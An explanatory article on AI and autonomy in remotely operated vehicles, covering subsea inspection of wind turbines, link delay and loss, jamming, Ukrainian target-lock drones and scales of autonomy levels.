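# AI in remotely operated vehicles and the safety of uncrewed systems

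## Remotely operated vehicles and where AI enters their control

A remotely operated vehicle has an operator in another location who is responsible for it and steers, supervises or advises it over a communication link. No one on board is in control. The vehicle, link and control station together form an uncrewed system (called "unmanned" in older texts). Remotely operated vehicles include underwater robots, drones, crewless boats and driverless cars, which have little in common mechanically.

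For decades, operators of remotely operated vehicles did most of the steering by hand. Software has since taken over more of the work, starting with simple tasks such as holding a depth and now including recognizing objects in camera images. Operators increasingly watch rather than steer, which raises a safety question for all these vehicles about what still protects people and property when the software makes the decisions.

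The market research firm Intelatus counts 825 designs and prototypes of uncrewed and autonomous surface and underwater craft, from more than 300 suppliers, according to MarineLink's August 2026 article *Autonomy Offshore*. The count does not measure how many craft are in use.

### Four families of vehicle

In practice, the abbreviation ROV means a tethered underwater vehicle rather than any remotely operated vehicle. Radio waves travel badly through water, so a cable carries commands down and pictures up, and usually power as well. *Remotely Operated Vehicle Taxonomy and Emerging Methods of Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*, by Dalhatu, Sa'ad and colleagues, describes ROVs ranging from small inspection vehicles that need only a joystick and a video display to work-class machines of more than 100 horsepower with a control room full of equipment and people. The operator, called a pilot,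 sees camera pictures, depth, heading and often a sonar image, and controls the thrusters, the lights and, on larger vehicles, a mechanical arm. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics*, by Abdullah, Blow and colleagues (2024), compares the pilot's narrow view to looking through a soda straw and reports that people steer the vehicle from a distance in over 75% of subsea deployments.

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no tether and follows a mission that its operators load beforehand. Inspection companies typically use AUVs and survey ships to scan wide areas with sonar, and manually piloted ROVs to inspect complicated structures up close, according to *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* (2026).

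A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Its operator usually sees video from an onboard camera beside a map showing the drone's position, height and battery charge. The operator either steers the drone directly with two sticks or sets a series of points for the autopilot to fly through.

The operator of a crewless surface vessel uses radar, cameras and the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio. The operator commands a heading and speed, or a whole route. Such a vessel can also carry an ROV, which gives the people ashore two vehicles to manage. In three weeks off Plymouth, ACUA Ocean and Forssea Robotics completed more than 40 deployments of a 170-kg ROV from a crewless boat, with all launches, dives and recoveries commanded from shore, according to Offshore Engineer's *ACUA, Forssea Complete Remote ROV-USV Trials*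 (2026).

Unlike operators of most other remotely operated vehicles, a driverless car's remote operator usually does not drive. When the car's software cannot resolve a situation, such as a lane blocked by a delivery van, the operator checks the car's camera feeds and the software's map of the surroundings, then answers a question or suggests a way past while the software continues to steer and brake.

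These families show three relationships between operator and machine. In *direct remote control*, the operator commands the motion continuously, for example by joystick. In *supervisory control*, the operator sets goals and watches while software commands the motion. In *remote assistance*, the usual arrangement for driverless cars, the operator gives answers or advice while the vehicle's software keeps control. A single job can move from one relationship to another. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), for instance, asked experts to imagine being a captain ashore in charge of ten ferries, who watches a ferry when something odd happens on it and takes manual control if necessary. Mixtures are also common. A pilot who switches on depth hold but keeps steering has delegated one axis of motion and kept the rest. Engineers have developed scales of autonomy to grade such divisions.

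### Under a wind turbine

Inspecting the foundation of an offshore wind turbine involves most of the difficulties of ROV work. The usual foundation is a monopile, a steel tube driven into the seabed, with a transition piece that joins it to the tower and a power cable that leaves it near the bottom. Salt water corrodes the steel, currents wash sand away from the monopile's base, and marine growth hides the damage. Deutsche Windtechnik, a maintenance company, says authorities such as Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency require underwater checks of structural integrity.

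Fugro, a survey company, carried out a large inspection of this kind between August and October 2023 at Hollandse Kust Zuid, a wind farm off the Dutch coast. A crewless boat mapped the seabed with sonar while an ROV did the visual work, and the operators sat across the North Sea in Aberdeen. A photograph in *Across the North Sea*, an account by the wind farm's part-owner Vattenfall, shows radar and underwater camera pictures on their screens. Fugro's *Hollandse Kust Zuid inspection* gives the scope as 140 turbines (Vattenfall counts 139), two substations and 260 cable protection systems. In more than 179 hours of inspection, the team found 17 minor issues and nothing significant, or roughly one finding every ten hours. Fugro describes visual inspection in this water as difficult, and operators normally spend long stretches watching murky water with nothing wrong in view.

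The pilot's tasks on such a dive are, in rough order:

- check the vehicle and start the data log;
- fly it to the foundation;
- hold it steady close to the steel, against the current;
- aim the cameras and lights, and recognise corrosion, cracks, cable defects or damaged anodes (blocks of metal that corrode in place of the steel);
- on some inspections, use a probe to measure how well the corrosion protection works;
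- pay the tether out and in, so that it neither snags on the structure nor holds the vehicle back;
- fly home and recover the vehicle.

Two people often share the work of operating an ROV. *Operator focused automation of ROV operations* (Teigland, Hassani and Møller, 2020) breaks down the routine of a Norwegian ROV that stays on the seabed for months at a time. In its example, opening or closing a valve takes 17 minutes from pre-flight check to parking. The pilot flies the vehicle and holds its position while a co-pilot works the arm. The pilots also continuously control the tether by watching its drum through a camera, though the paper's task table omits this.

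### Once round the control loop

The pilot of any of these vehicles steers it through a control loop. On an ROV, the camera, sonar, depth gauge and compass measure the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. A link, made up of a tether to the boat and a radio or satellite channel to shore, carries the readings to the pilot's display. The pilot judges that the current has pushed the vehicle half a metre to the left and moves the joystick. The command travels back along the link, the thrusters turn, the vehicle moves, and the camera shows the result. Each pass through the loop includes some delay, or latency, so the pilot is always correcting for a position the vehicle has already left.

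Software can enter at every step.

| Step | What the person does | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Points cameras and lamps | Sharpen murky pictures; combine several readings into one estimate of position |
| Link | Notices a frozen picture | Compress video; detect a lost connection and start a safe response |
| Display | Pieces together a scene from several views | Draw a view from behind the vehicle; mark suspected defects |
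| Judgement | Decides what the picture means and what to do next | Classify defects; plan a route; propose an action |
| Command | Moves the joystick | Hold depth or position; follow waypoints; block commands beyond a limit |
| Actuators | Watches for a weak or fouled thruster | Share the wanted motion among the thrusters; compensate for a failed one |

The consequences of a software error differ from row to row. If software overlooks a crack, a damaged foundation stays in service, but the next inspection may still catch it. An error of two metres in the vehicle's estimated position can send it into the structure within seconds. Software that processes the picture before the pilot sees it can also affect the pilot's ability to notice that something has gone wrong.

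*LOTUSim-Energy* (Grosset, Dubromel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for drones, boats and underwater vehicles at a wind farm, and tabulates how software and pilots would likely divide the work of turbine inspection. The table assigns software the survey of the seabed around the foundation and the check of the cable route. The ROV pilot keeps direct or shared control for anode checks and the removal of marine growth (in shared control, operator and software both contribute to the same motion command). Roughly, software handles open water and the pilot handles close work, though the table also assigns the inspection of mooring lines to software. The table is more a plan than a finding, because the team demonstrated only some of the tasks, and only in simulation.

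### Written rules and learned behaviour

The term "AI" is too broad to be useful in a discussion of safety. Much of the software in the control loop is conventional automation, in which an engineer has specified what the machine does. In depth hold, the simplest case, the controller subtracts the depth measured by a pressure sensor from the depth the pilot has set. The vertical thrusters push in proportion to the difference, with further terms for an error that persists or changes quickly. Station-keeping does the same for horizontal position, and waypoint following steers towards one coordinate after another. The waypoint follower of Grosset and colleagues treats a waypoint as reached when the vessel is within half a metre, and it caps the vessel's speed at a set value. An engineer who doubts its behaviour can read and change both numbers.

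The same simulator contains a different kind of software, a detector for cracks and corrosion. It belongs to a family of neural networks called YOLO, which find and label objects in images. Developers show such a network many pictures in which people have marked the cracks (its training data) and adjust its internal numbers until its output agrees with the marks. They do not write a rule for what a crack looks like. Software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data is called a *learned component*. It can do tasks that no one knows how to write rules for. For the same reason, no one can tell from its internal numbers what it will do with a picture unlike those it has seen.

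Images taken at sea often differ from those a detector was trained on. For example, a detector trained on clear photographs of bare steel may be used in the southern North Sea, where the images contain silt, weed and glare. Abdullah and colleagues describe this glare, which occurs when particles in the water reflect the ROV's light back at the camera. The difference between a learned component's operating conditions and those in its training data is called *distribution shift*. It may cause a network to miss real cracks or mistake barnacles for cracks, and the network may report these false cracks with as much confidence as before. Grosset and colleagues show examples of detections under water and in the air, but leave simulating degraded underwater images and benchmarking fault detection to future work.

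Designers try to contain the problem by stating an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend a system to work. For a driverless car, these may be certain streets, speeds and weather. For the boat and ROV at Hollandse Kust Zuid, they would include the limits Vattenfall gives of 19 knots for wind and 1.5 metres for waves. Wind and waves are easy to measure, but it is harder to measure whether the water looks like the training images. Stated limits also protect people only if a person or device notices when the vehicle has crossed them.

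A second distinction, between automatic and autonomous, is often confused with this one. Dalhatu and colleagues call a system automatic if it carries out pre-programmed commands without choosing, and autonomous if it recognises circumstances and decides accordingly. Neither term indicates whether a system uses machine learning, since a route planner made entirely of written rules may choose among a thousand paths, while a learned crack detector may only draw boxes on a screen. Engineers can also simplify the software's task by arranging the surroundings. In trials down to 90 metres, the ROV in *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* approached its station by acoustic positioning and then steered into it using visual markers, which a corroding foundation does not have.

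In wind-farm inspection, machine learning has so far been used mainly to interpret images. For an ecology survey at a Dutch wind farm, Fugro and its partners added computer vision to an ROV that people controlled from Aberdeen, as SWZ Maritime (2025) reported. An Irish project that runs until 2029 aims to detect growth, cracks and damage automatically, according to TechCentral.ie's *Underwater robots to support offshore wind energy generation*. The state is still funding research into automatic detection, which suggests that the problem is not solved.

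### Why operators want automation

The first consideration is cost, and most of it goes on the ship. Teigland and colleagues put the day rate of an ROV system at $3,000 to $50,000, depending on whether the vessel is included. Dalhatu and colleagues describe vessels costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. In *Supervised Autonomy Bridges the Gap in ROV Inspections*, an article from about 2018 in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, a Schlumberger manager recalled ROV day rates of up to $100,000. The magazine estimated that vessels accounted for about 60% of a $3 billion market in subsea inspection and repair.

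More recent figures come from people with a commercial interest, and they agree on little except that the ship is expensive. The head of Bubble Robotics, a start-up that wants to keep robots at sea without a ship, claims in MarineLink's *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology* that vessels, crews and heavy equipment cost up to $100,000 a day, and that vessels and crews make up 80 to 90% of the cost of an offshore inspection. Marine Technology News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations and Frontier Robotics Feature Human-AI Autonomous Maritime Training* (2026) says subsea campaigns often cost more than $130,000 per mission, but gives no source.

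Using an uncrewed boat removes the need for a ship's crew, whether or not the boat's software uses machine learning. In the Plymouth trials, the partners held the ROV on task partly by hand and partly by dynamic positioning, the conventional automation that keeps a vessel in place with its thrusters. ACUA's chief executive claims significant savings from fewer support vessels and fewer people offshore, but gives no figures. If he is right, most of the saving comes from remote control. AI could add a smaller saving by reducing the crew ashore, perhaps from two pilots to one.

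Remote operation also reduces danger by keeping people off the water. Coolen et al. (2025) describe sampling by divers in Dutch wind farms as increasingly impractical because of stricter safety rules and higher costs, and tested a scraper on an ROV as a substitute. The Guide to a Floating Offshore Wind Farm reserves diving for exceptional circumstances. Fugro claims that its 2023 inspection saved 35,000 offshore work hours and cut carbon dioxide emissions by 95% compared with a traditional survey vessel. Over two months, those hours equal about 24 people aboard day and night, or twice as many if only twelve-hour shifts are counted. Fugro does not say which ship it used for comparison. These gains come from working at a distance, which also makes repairs harder. Ocean Infinity, a company that runs such operations, concedes in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating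 Without People* that immediate physical repair is not always possible, so crews must plan recovery in advance and need more robust communications.

There is less evidence than one might expect for the popular argument that AI would relieve the pilot. Teigland and colleagues asked eight pilots to rate each task from 1 to 3 for time pressure, mental effort and stress, then multiplied the three ratings for a score from 1 to 27. Station-keeping averaged 1.44 and flying the vehicle 1.07. The mechanical arm had the highest average, at 1.92. The three pilots who worked offshore gave the arm 4.21, compared with 1.04 from those ashore, but three is a very small group, and all eight pilots were rating, from memory, familiar work at a calm, fixed site. Pilots working in silt and current might answer differently. The arm's jerky movement bothered these pilots, and Teigland and colleagues propose fixing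 it with better conventional control. For the tether drum, however, they suggest a neural network that would use images from the drum's camera to imitate what pilots do.

The case for on-board software is strongest where a poor communication link limits what the operator can see and delays their intervention. Without a tether, an underwater vehicle has to communicate by sound. The system in JPT's article sent 100 kilobits per second across a kilometre of water in tests, enough for some video, but its developer said of steering over such a channel, "You're not going to be able to pilot the vehicle". So software on board steered, while the operator could watch and change the plan. Moving the pilot ashore also strengthens the case for on-board software, even when the tether stays, because it brings more delay and periodic loss of communication, as Teigland and colleagues note.

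## Delay, bandwidth and loss of the link

The link's delay, its data rate and how often it fails largely determine how much autonomy a vehicle needs, because onboard software has to do whatever the operator cannot do through the link in time.

### What each link can carry

The optical fibre in a tether is by far the best link. Light travels three kilometres along it and back in about 0.03 milliseconds (ms), and *Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* (2025) gives the fibre's maximum capacity as 10 terabits a second. Live high-resolution video needs about 5 megabits a second, the target rate for emergency work in *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025).

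Without the tether, most of this capacity disappears. Salt water conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves, as *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) explains, while silt and the water itself scatter and absorb light. Only sound works beyond about 100 metres, according to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024). Low-frequency sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres but carries little data, and the high frequencies that carry more fade within tens of metres. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026) puts the data rate of underwater sound at 10 bits to 100 kilobits a second. At 10 kilobits a second, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 40 seconds to send. The vehicle therefore has to choose what to send, and *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater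 Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) suggests that an onboard language model could help pick out the most useful information.

Driverless cars depend mostly on mobile networks. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) collects earlier measurements of 4G delay, which vary widely. The delay averaged 82 ms in one set of urban drives in the United States, and a later study found delays of up to 358 ms.

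A crewless boat far from land needs a satellite link. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) reports a delay of about 20 ms between ship and ground gateway on SpaceX's low-orbit network. Median upload rates on the two ships were 16 and 24 megabits a second per terminal, but these figures reflect how much passengers sent rather than the link's capacity. In the busiest minute, one terminal sustained 71 megabits a second. The gateway may also be far from the operator, which adds delay. In *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025), switching from a land line to Starlink raised the median round trip to Helsinki from 15 to 85 ms.

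| Link | Delay | Data rate | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre tether | About 0.03 ms there and back over 3 km (calculated) | Up to 10 Tb/s | 10 km | *Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* |
| Wi-Fi radio | About 50 ms | 500 Mb/s | 10 to 300 m | Trautmannsheimer and colleagues |
| 4G mobile network | 82 ms on average in one test, up to 358 ms in another | 3 to 8 Mb/s on average | Network coverage | Trautmannsheimer and colleagues |
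| Low-orbit satellite | 20 ms to the gateway, 85 ms for one full round trip | 16 to 24 Mb/s upload in ordinary use | Open sky | *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships*; *Starlink in Northern Europe* |
| Underwater sound | 1.3 s there and back per km (calculated) | 10 b/s to 100 kb/s | 100 m to 20 km | *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* |
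| Underwater light | Negligible | Up to 100 Mb/s | 100 m | *Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* |
| Underwater radio | Negligible | Up to 10 Mb/s | 1 m | *Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* |

These are mostly figures for the network alone. The operator waits longer, because the camera has to capture each frame, one computer has to compress it, and another has to unpack and draw it. In one remote-driving system that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite, 4G added a median of only 36 ms compared with a cable, but the full delay from camera to screen was 150 to 200 ms, so a faster network would not remove much of it. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports 202 ms in a road trial over 5G.

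### Stopping in time

The simplest way to see what a delay costs is to work out how far a vehicle travels before it stops. If it moves at speed v and brakes at a rate a, the distance from the moment a hazard appears is

d = v(t_link + t_human) + v²/2a

where t_link is the delay of the picture plus the delay of the command, and t_human is the operator's reaction time. Take a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a link delay of 0.2 seconds, a reaction time of 1.0 second and braking at 6 m/s². The car covers 15 × 1.2 = 18 metres before the brakes bite and 225/12 = 18.75 metres while they work, which makes 36.75 metres in all.

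Only 3 of those metres come from the link's delay, while the operator's one-second reaction time adds 15. A car that brakes using its own sensors avoids both delays, apart from its computing time, and so saves up to 18 metres, nearly half the total. Emergency braking should therefore be done on board even when the link is excellent. Over the 4G connection in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), commands took about 100 ms to reach a model car and data took 300 ms to come back, which would account for 6 metres at the same speed.

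The proportions are reversed for underwater sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a signal takes 4 seconds to cover 3 kilometres and return. An ROV that used an acoustic link instead of a tether and moved at 0.5 metres per second would travel 2 metres in that time, even before any reaction time is added. When it is working close to a monopile, the ROV may be only 2 metres from the steel.

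### Why delayed steering oscillates

Delay can also make a pilot overcorrect when there is no emergency. Suppose a pilot sees the vehicle to the left of its mark and moves it right. When the vehicle reaches the mark, the delayed picture still shows it on the left, so the pilot keeps moving it right. By the time the picture shows the vehicle on the mark, it is well to the right, and the pilot starts to overcorrect to the left.

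A one-line model captures this. Let x be the distance from the mark and T the total delay. The pilot moves the vehicle back at a speed proportional to the error on the screen:

rate of change of x = −k × (x as it was T seconds ago)

The number k is the gain, or how hard the pilot corrects. With a gain of 0.5 per second, an error of one metre produces a correction of half a metre per second. Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly at any gain. With delay, there is a threshold at which the error swings as a sine wave of constant size. The rate of change of a sine wave is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the wave, so the equation balances at this threshold only if the delay lasts a quarter of a cycle. This means ωT = π/2, where ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. The two sides of the equation must also match in size, so ω = k. Together these give kT = π/2, or about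 1.57. Below that value the error dies out, and above it the swings grow until something limits them.

For the sound channel, with its 4-second delay, the gain has to stay below 0.39 per second, and at that limit each swing lasts 16 seconds. To avoid any overshoot, the pilot must keep kT at or below 1/e (about 0.37), which limits the gain to about 0.09 per second. At that gain, a current of 0.1 metres per second would hold the vehicle 1.1 metres off its mark, because the correction is too weak to cancel the current until the error is that large.

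Real vehicles have momentum and pilots think ahead, so the exact limit does not apply to them. Researchers use more detailed equations of the same kind. Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), for example, fit a delay equation to the paths of remotely driven vehicles to estimate the loop's overall delay and how the operator steers. Speed acts much like gain, since the same turn of the wheel moves a fast car sideways sooner than a slow one. In the 5G road trial, the car took up to 750 ms to follow a steering command, mostly because of its own steering mechanism, and the team considered it safe only below 20 km/h.

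In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell at MIT had volunteers handle objects with a remote manipulator that responded only after a delay. Without being told to, the volunteers began making one small move at a time, waiting to see its result before making the next. This "move and wait" strategy prevents oscillation because the operator never corrects an error using an outdated picture. It adds roughly one full delay per move, so a job of 30 moves over the 4-second channel includes two minutes of waiting.

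Moving and waiting also works only if nothing happens during the wait. A manipulator bolted to a bench stays put, but an ROV in a current of half a metre per second drifts 2 metres in four seconds, so its operator can use this method only if onboard software holds the vehicle still. The method does not work for a car in traffic, because the remote driver cannot pause between movements.

### How much delay people tolerate

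Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested remote driving in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Their 25 participants, mostly young people from the university, each made five drives past obstacles such as a construction site, a broken railway barrier and pedestrians leaving a bus. In four drives, the team added a delay of 100 or 300 ms and limited the video to 500 or 2,000 kilobits a second. The fifth had no added delay and video at 9,000 kilobits a second. The simulator itself took about 413 ms to show a turn of the wheel on the screen, so the total delay ranged from about 400 to 700 ms.

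The longer delay made participants reverse the steering wheel more often, as the oscillation model predicts. Average speed hardly changed, and with the better video it stayed within 2 km/h of the best case even at 300 ms of added delay. Crashes were 2.29 times as frequent with 300 ms of added delay as with 100 ms, but they were rare, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 7.55 is compatible with anything from about a third fewer crashes to more than seven times as many. The team puts more emphasis on its heart measurements, which it interprets as early signs of overload. These measurements need checking because the results table shows both heart rate and the interval between beats rising with delay, although the interval should shorten as heart rate rises.

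In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot by joystick, with delays from 0 to 500 ms, to look for a threshold. Between 200 and 300 ms, the participants slowed down significantly and strayed further from the path. The researchers propose a maximum delay of 400 ms, largely because little changed between 400 and 500 ms, but a study of ten people could easily miss a real change.

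Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, collected 700 drives from 20 people on a double lane change, with delays of up to 900 ms. They put the threshold for effective teleoperation at 300 ms, but their pairwise comparisons support a higher one. The path error at 400 ms does not differ significantly from the error with no delay, and the difference becomes clear only at 500 ms. At 900 ms, drivers went faster instead of slowing down and often left the track. Lim and colleagues interpret this as drivers giving up trying to control the car.

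An engineer cannot take 300 ms from these papers as a limit. Chen and Lim count only the delay they added, while the Munich team measured the whole loop and found 413 ms before adding any. Allowing the network 300 ms on top of a system like Munich's would give the operator a total delay of about 700 ms. The delay an operator can handle also depends on the task. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers often coped with 300 ms when the task was simple or slow, but did clearly worse when weaving between pylons. All these experiments also held the delay fairly constant, whereas the delay on real networks varies. A network's average delay is therefore a poor guide to its safety, since operators can learn to anticipate a steady delay. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several studies in which small, stable delays did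 less harm than highly variable ones.

### Noticing that the link has gone

A vehicle cannot detect a failed link from silence alone, because the operator may have nothing to send. The usual solution is a regular signal called a heartbeat. The control station sends a short message several times a second, whether or not the operator touches the controls, and each message restarts a timer on the vehicle. If the timer runs out, the vehicle treats the link as lost and begins its fallback, such as stopping or returning home. The control station needs its own timer, because a link can fail in only one direction and leave the operator watching clear video from a vehicle that no longer receives commands.

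The length of the timeout is a compromise between false alarms and a slow response to a lost link. Suppose the station sends ten heartbeats a second and the network drops one in a hundred at random. A vehicle that reacts to two missing heartbeats in a row will raise a false alarm about 3.6 times an hour, and one that waits for three will do so about once in 28 hours. On real networks false alarms tend to be more frequent, because losses come in bunches when a car passes behind a building or a satellite terminal changes satellites. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026) describes Starlink's handover intervals of 15 seconds, which create 240 opportunities an hour for a short gap. A car that stops in its lane at every gap endangers the traffic behind it, and its operators will soon want a longer timeout.

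If the timeout is too long, the vehicle carries on with its last command. At 15 metres per second, a car with a 2-second timeout travels 30 metres before it starts to brake. An ROV at 0.5 metres per second covers one metre in the same time, so its timeout can be longer in open water, though perhaps not beside a foundation. A sensible design ties the timeout to speed and surroundings, or reacts in two steps, slowing the vehicle after a short interruption and starting the full fallback after a longer one.

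A timer also cannot detect a network that slows down without dropping messages. Heartbeats still arrive at the usual rate, only late. This is dangerous because the vehicle executes commands that the operator gave seconds ago for a different situation. To detect the delay, the station has to timestamp each message, and the vehicle has to reject messages that are too old.

### Jamming and false signals

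An attacker can also cut the link deliberately by *jamming*, which means transmitting on the same frequencies so strongly that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. Encryption does not help, because the jammer doesn't need to read the message. The heartbeat timer detects the loss, but an attacker who knows how the vehicle will respond can exploit that response. A Ukrainian officer in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) describes Russian drones that, when jammed, turn back to the last place where they had a signal. His unit then switches the jammer off, the drone comes forward again, and the unit repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

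False positioning signals are harder to notice. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. The receiver then calculates a wrong position without raising an alarm, and an autopilot that is working correctly steers the vehicle to the wrong place. The defence is to compare the satellite position with something the attacker does not control, such as motion sensors or a camera view of the ground.

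An intruder on the command link sends orders that appear to come from the operator. The same Ukrainian unit for a time used a command that told a drone to reconnect. The drone dropped its real controller, failed to find it again and fell. A heartbeat timer does not protect against this, because messages keep arriving. The vehicle has to check that each command comes from its own station, usually with a code that only a holder of a secret key can compute and a counter that prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded command.

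A tethered ROV's cable is difficult to jam. But if the ROV hangs below a crewless boat, its commands first reach the boat by satellite or radio, and the boat also finds its position by satellite, so the pair is as exposed to jamming as any drone.

### Guidance on board in Ukraine

Designers of drones for the war in Ukraine have to expect the link to fail. Both sides jam heavily, and small attack drones often lose their signal in the last seconds before impact, according to a drone unit's analyst in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. To cope with this, many Ukrainian drones now have a "target lock". The pilot flies towards the target and marks it in the video, then onboard software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it without needing the link.

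*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) describes a test that its reporter watched at The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer. The company's module, a camera and a small computer with a neural network trained on combat footage, takes over from the pilot for the last 500 metres. The pilot locked on to an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road and let go of the stick, and the unarmed drone flew to the car by itself. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units already use the drone. But this was a single demonstration on the manufacturer's own ground, and the report mentions no jamming. The company's founder claims that AI can make a fighter "10,000 times more effective" but offers no hit rates to support this.

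Russian designers have responded to the same pressure. The Kyiv Independent reports that some of Russia's Geran long-range drones can steer themselves to a target that a pilot has selected, even after jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's military intelligence has also found a system on a recent Geran that keeps the drone on its route without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a similar warning from a Ukrainian defence adviser. The similarity between the two sides' devices is better evidence for the effect of jamming than any one company's account.

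A drone's own manoeuvres can also break the link, without enemy action. Ukraine's Hornet drone is linked to its operator through a Starlink terminal, and El HuffPost notes that a sharp turn or steep dive can swing the antenna away from the satellites. The link is therefore most likely to fail during the attack, when the drone manoeuvres hardest.

It is less clear how much the Hornet's software does on its own. El HuffPost's analyst says people still have a significant role in all the systems now in use, especially in choosing the target. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), a weapons expert describes Hornets that fly to a rough area over 100 miles away, then use AI to direct themselves onto Russian military targets as they find them. In the analyst's account the software carries out a person's decision, while in the expert's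 it also finds the targets and the person chooses little more than the area. This difference matters greatly in the debate over autonomous weapons.

Target lock is useful when jamming cuts the link, but the jamming also prevents the operator from calling the drone off, even after realising that the targeted vehicle is civilian. The longer a drone flies alone, the more can go wrong. One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* considers a 200-kilometre flight without an operator, on which an error could make the drone a threat to its own side or to civilians. He expects the operator to remain necessary for some time, if only to guide the drone to the right area before contact breaks.

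## Levels of autonomy and the division of control

Accounts of Ukraine's Hornet drone differ on whether a person or the software picks the target, but people call it "autonomous" either way. Engineers and regulators have tried to be more exact by using *levels of autonomy*, which grade how much of a task the software does without a person. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes seven scales for assigning these levels, most of them for ships. The scales conflict because they measure different things.

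### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from underwater work. Thomas Sheridan, who had earlier studied delayed manipulators, published it with William Verplank in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The American Bureau of Shipping uses a version that the National Academies reproduce. In it, the computer

1. gives no help, so the person decides and does everything;
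2. lists all the options;
3. cuts the list to a few;
4. recommends one;
5. carries out its recommendation if the person approves;
6. carries it out unless the person objects within a set time;
7. acts, then tells the person;
8. acts, and tells the person only if asked;
9. acts, and tells the person only if its program calls for it;
10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The most important step for safety is from level 5 to level 6, because a level 6 vehicle goes ahead if the operator does not respond, whereas a level 5 vehicle waits. An operator may fail to respond because they are distracted or their link has failed.

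Delay can also turn level 6 into level 7. Suppose an underwater vehicle 3 kilometres away proposes a move over an acoustic link. The proposal takes 2 seconds to arrive, the operator needs at least 1 second to react, and the veto takes 2 seconds to travel back. If the vehicle waits only 4 seconds, it will always move before a veto can reach it. The operator still has a formal right to object, but in practice only learns what the vehicle has done.

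The ten levels mainly grade decisions and the actions that follow, so they are harder to apply to software that only helps a person see. To address this, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages in their 2000 paper *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have its own level. When an ROV inspects a foundation, the camera and sonar acquire the information, a person or software works out whether a dark line is a crack, someone decides whether to go closer, and the thrusters move the vehicle. A crack detector automates much of the analysis and nothing after it. Depth hold automates all four stages, but only for one simple quantity.

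Parasuraman and his colleagues also proposed a way to choose the levels. Designers should first ask how automating a stage affects the person, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills. They should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A designer who follows this advice might heavily automate the analysis of pictures but leave the decision to approach the steel to the pilot.

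Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, built the four stages into a scale that runs from A0 (human operated) to A4 (full automation). In the version reproduced by the National Academies, the system at A2 acquires and analyses the information and starts the action, but a person has to confirm the decision. At A3 and A4 the system does all four stages. The only difference is that it keeps a person informed at A3, but at A4 does so only in an emergency. A scale based on the four stages therefore also needs to record who is monitoring the system.

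### Surroundings, remote drivers and crews

A vehicle that crosses an empty test tank in a straight line without help would score near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, although it can do very little. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took account of this in its ALFUS framework. The framework came from a working group of US government agencies, several of which had already described their own levels, and the group's first client was an army procurement programme. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004) bases a vehicle's level on how complex its mission is, how difficult its surroundings are and how much it interacts with people. The 2008 document of the same title uses the term "human independence" for the last of these, so a vehicle that needs less help scores higher.

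ALFUS has a detailed model, with separate measurements for each of the three factors, and a summary that reduces them to one number, usually from 0 to 10. The summary is easier to use in a contract but loses information. A vehicle that does a simple job alone in rough water and one that does a complicated job in calm water with some help could receive the same number.

The usual scale for cars is SAE International's J3016 standard. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes in some conditions while the driver stays fully alert. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to operate in, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere that a person could drive.

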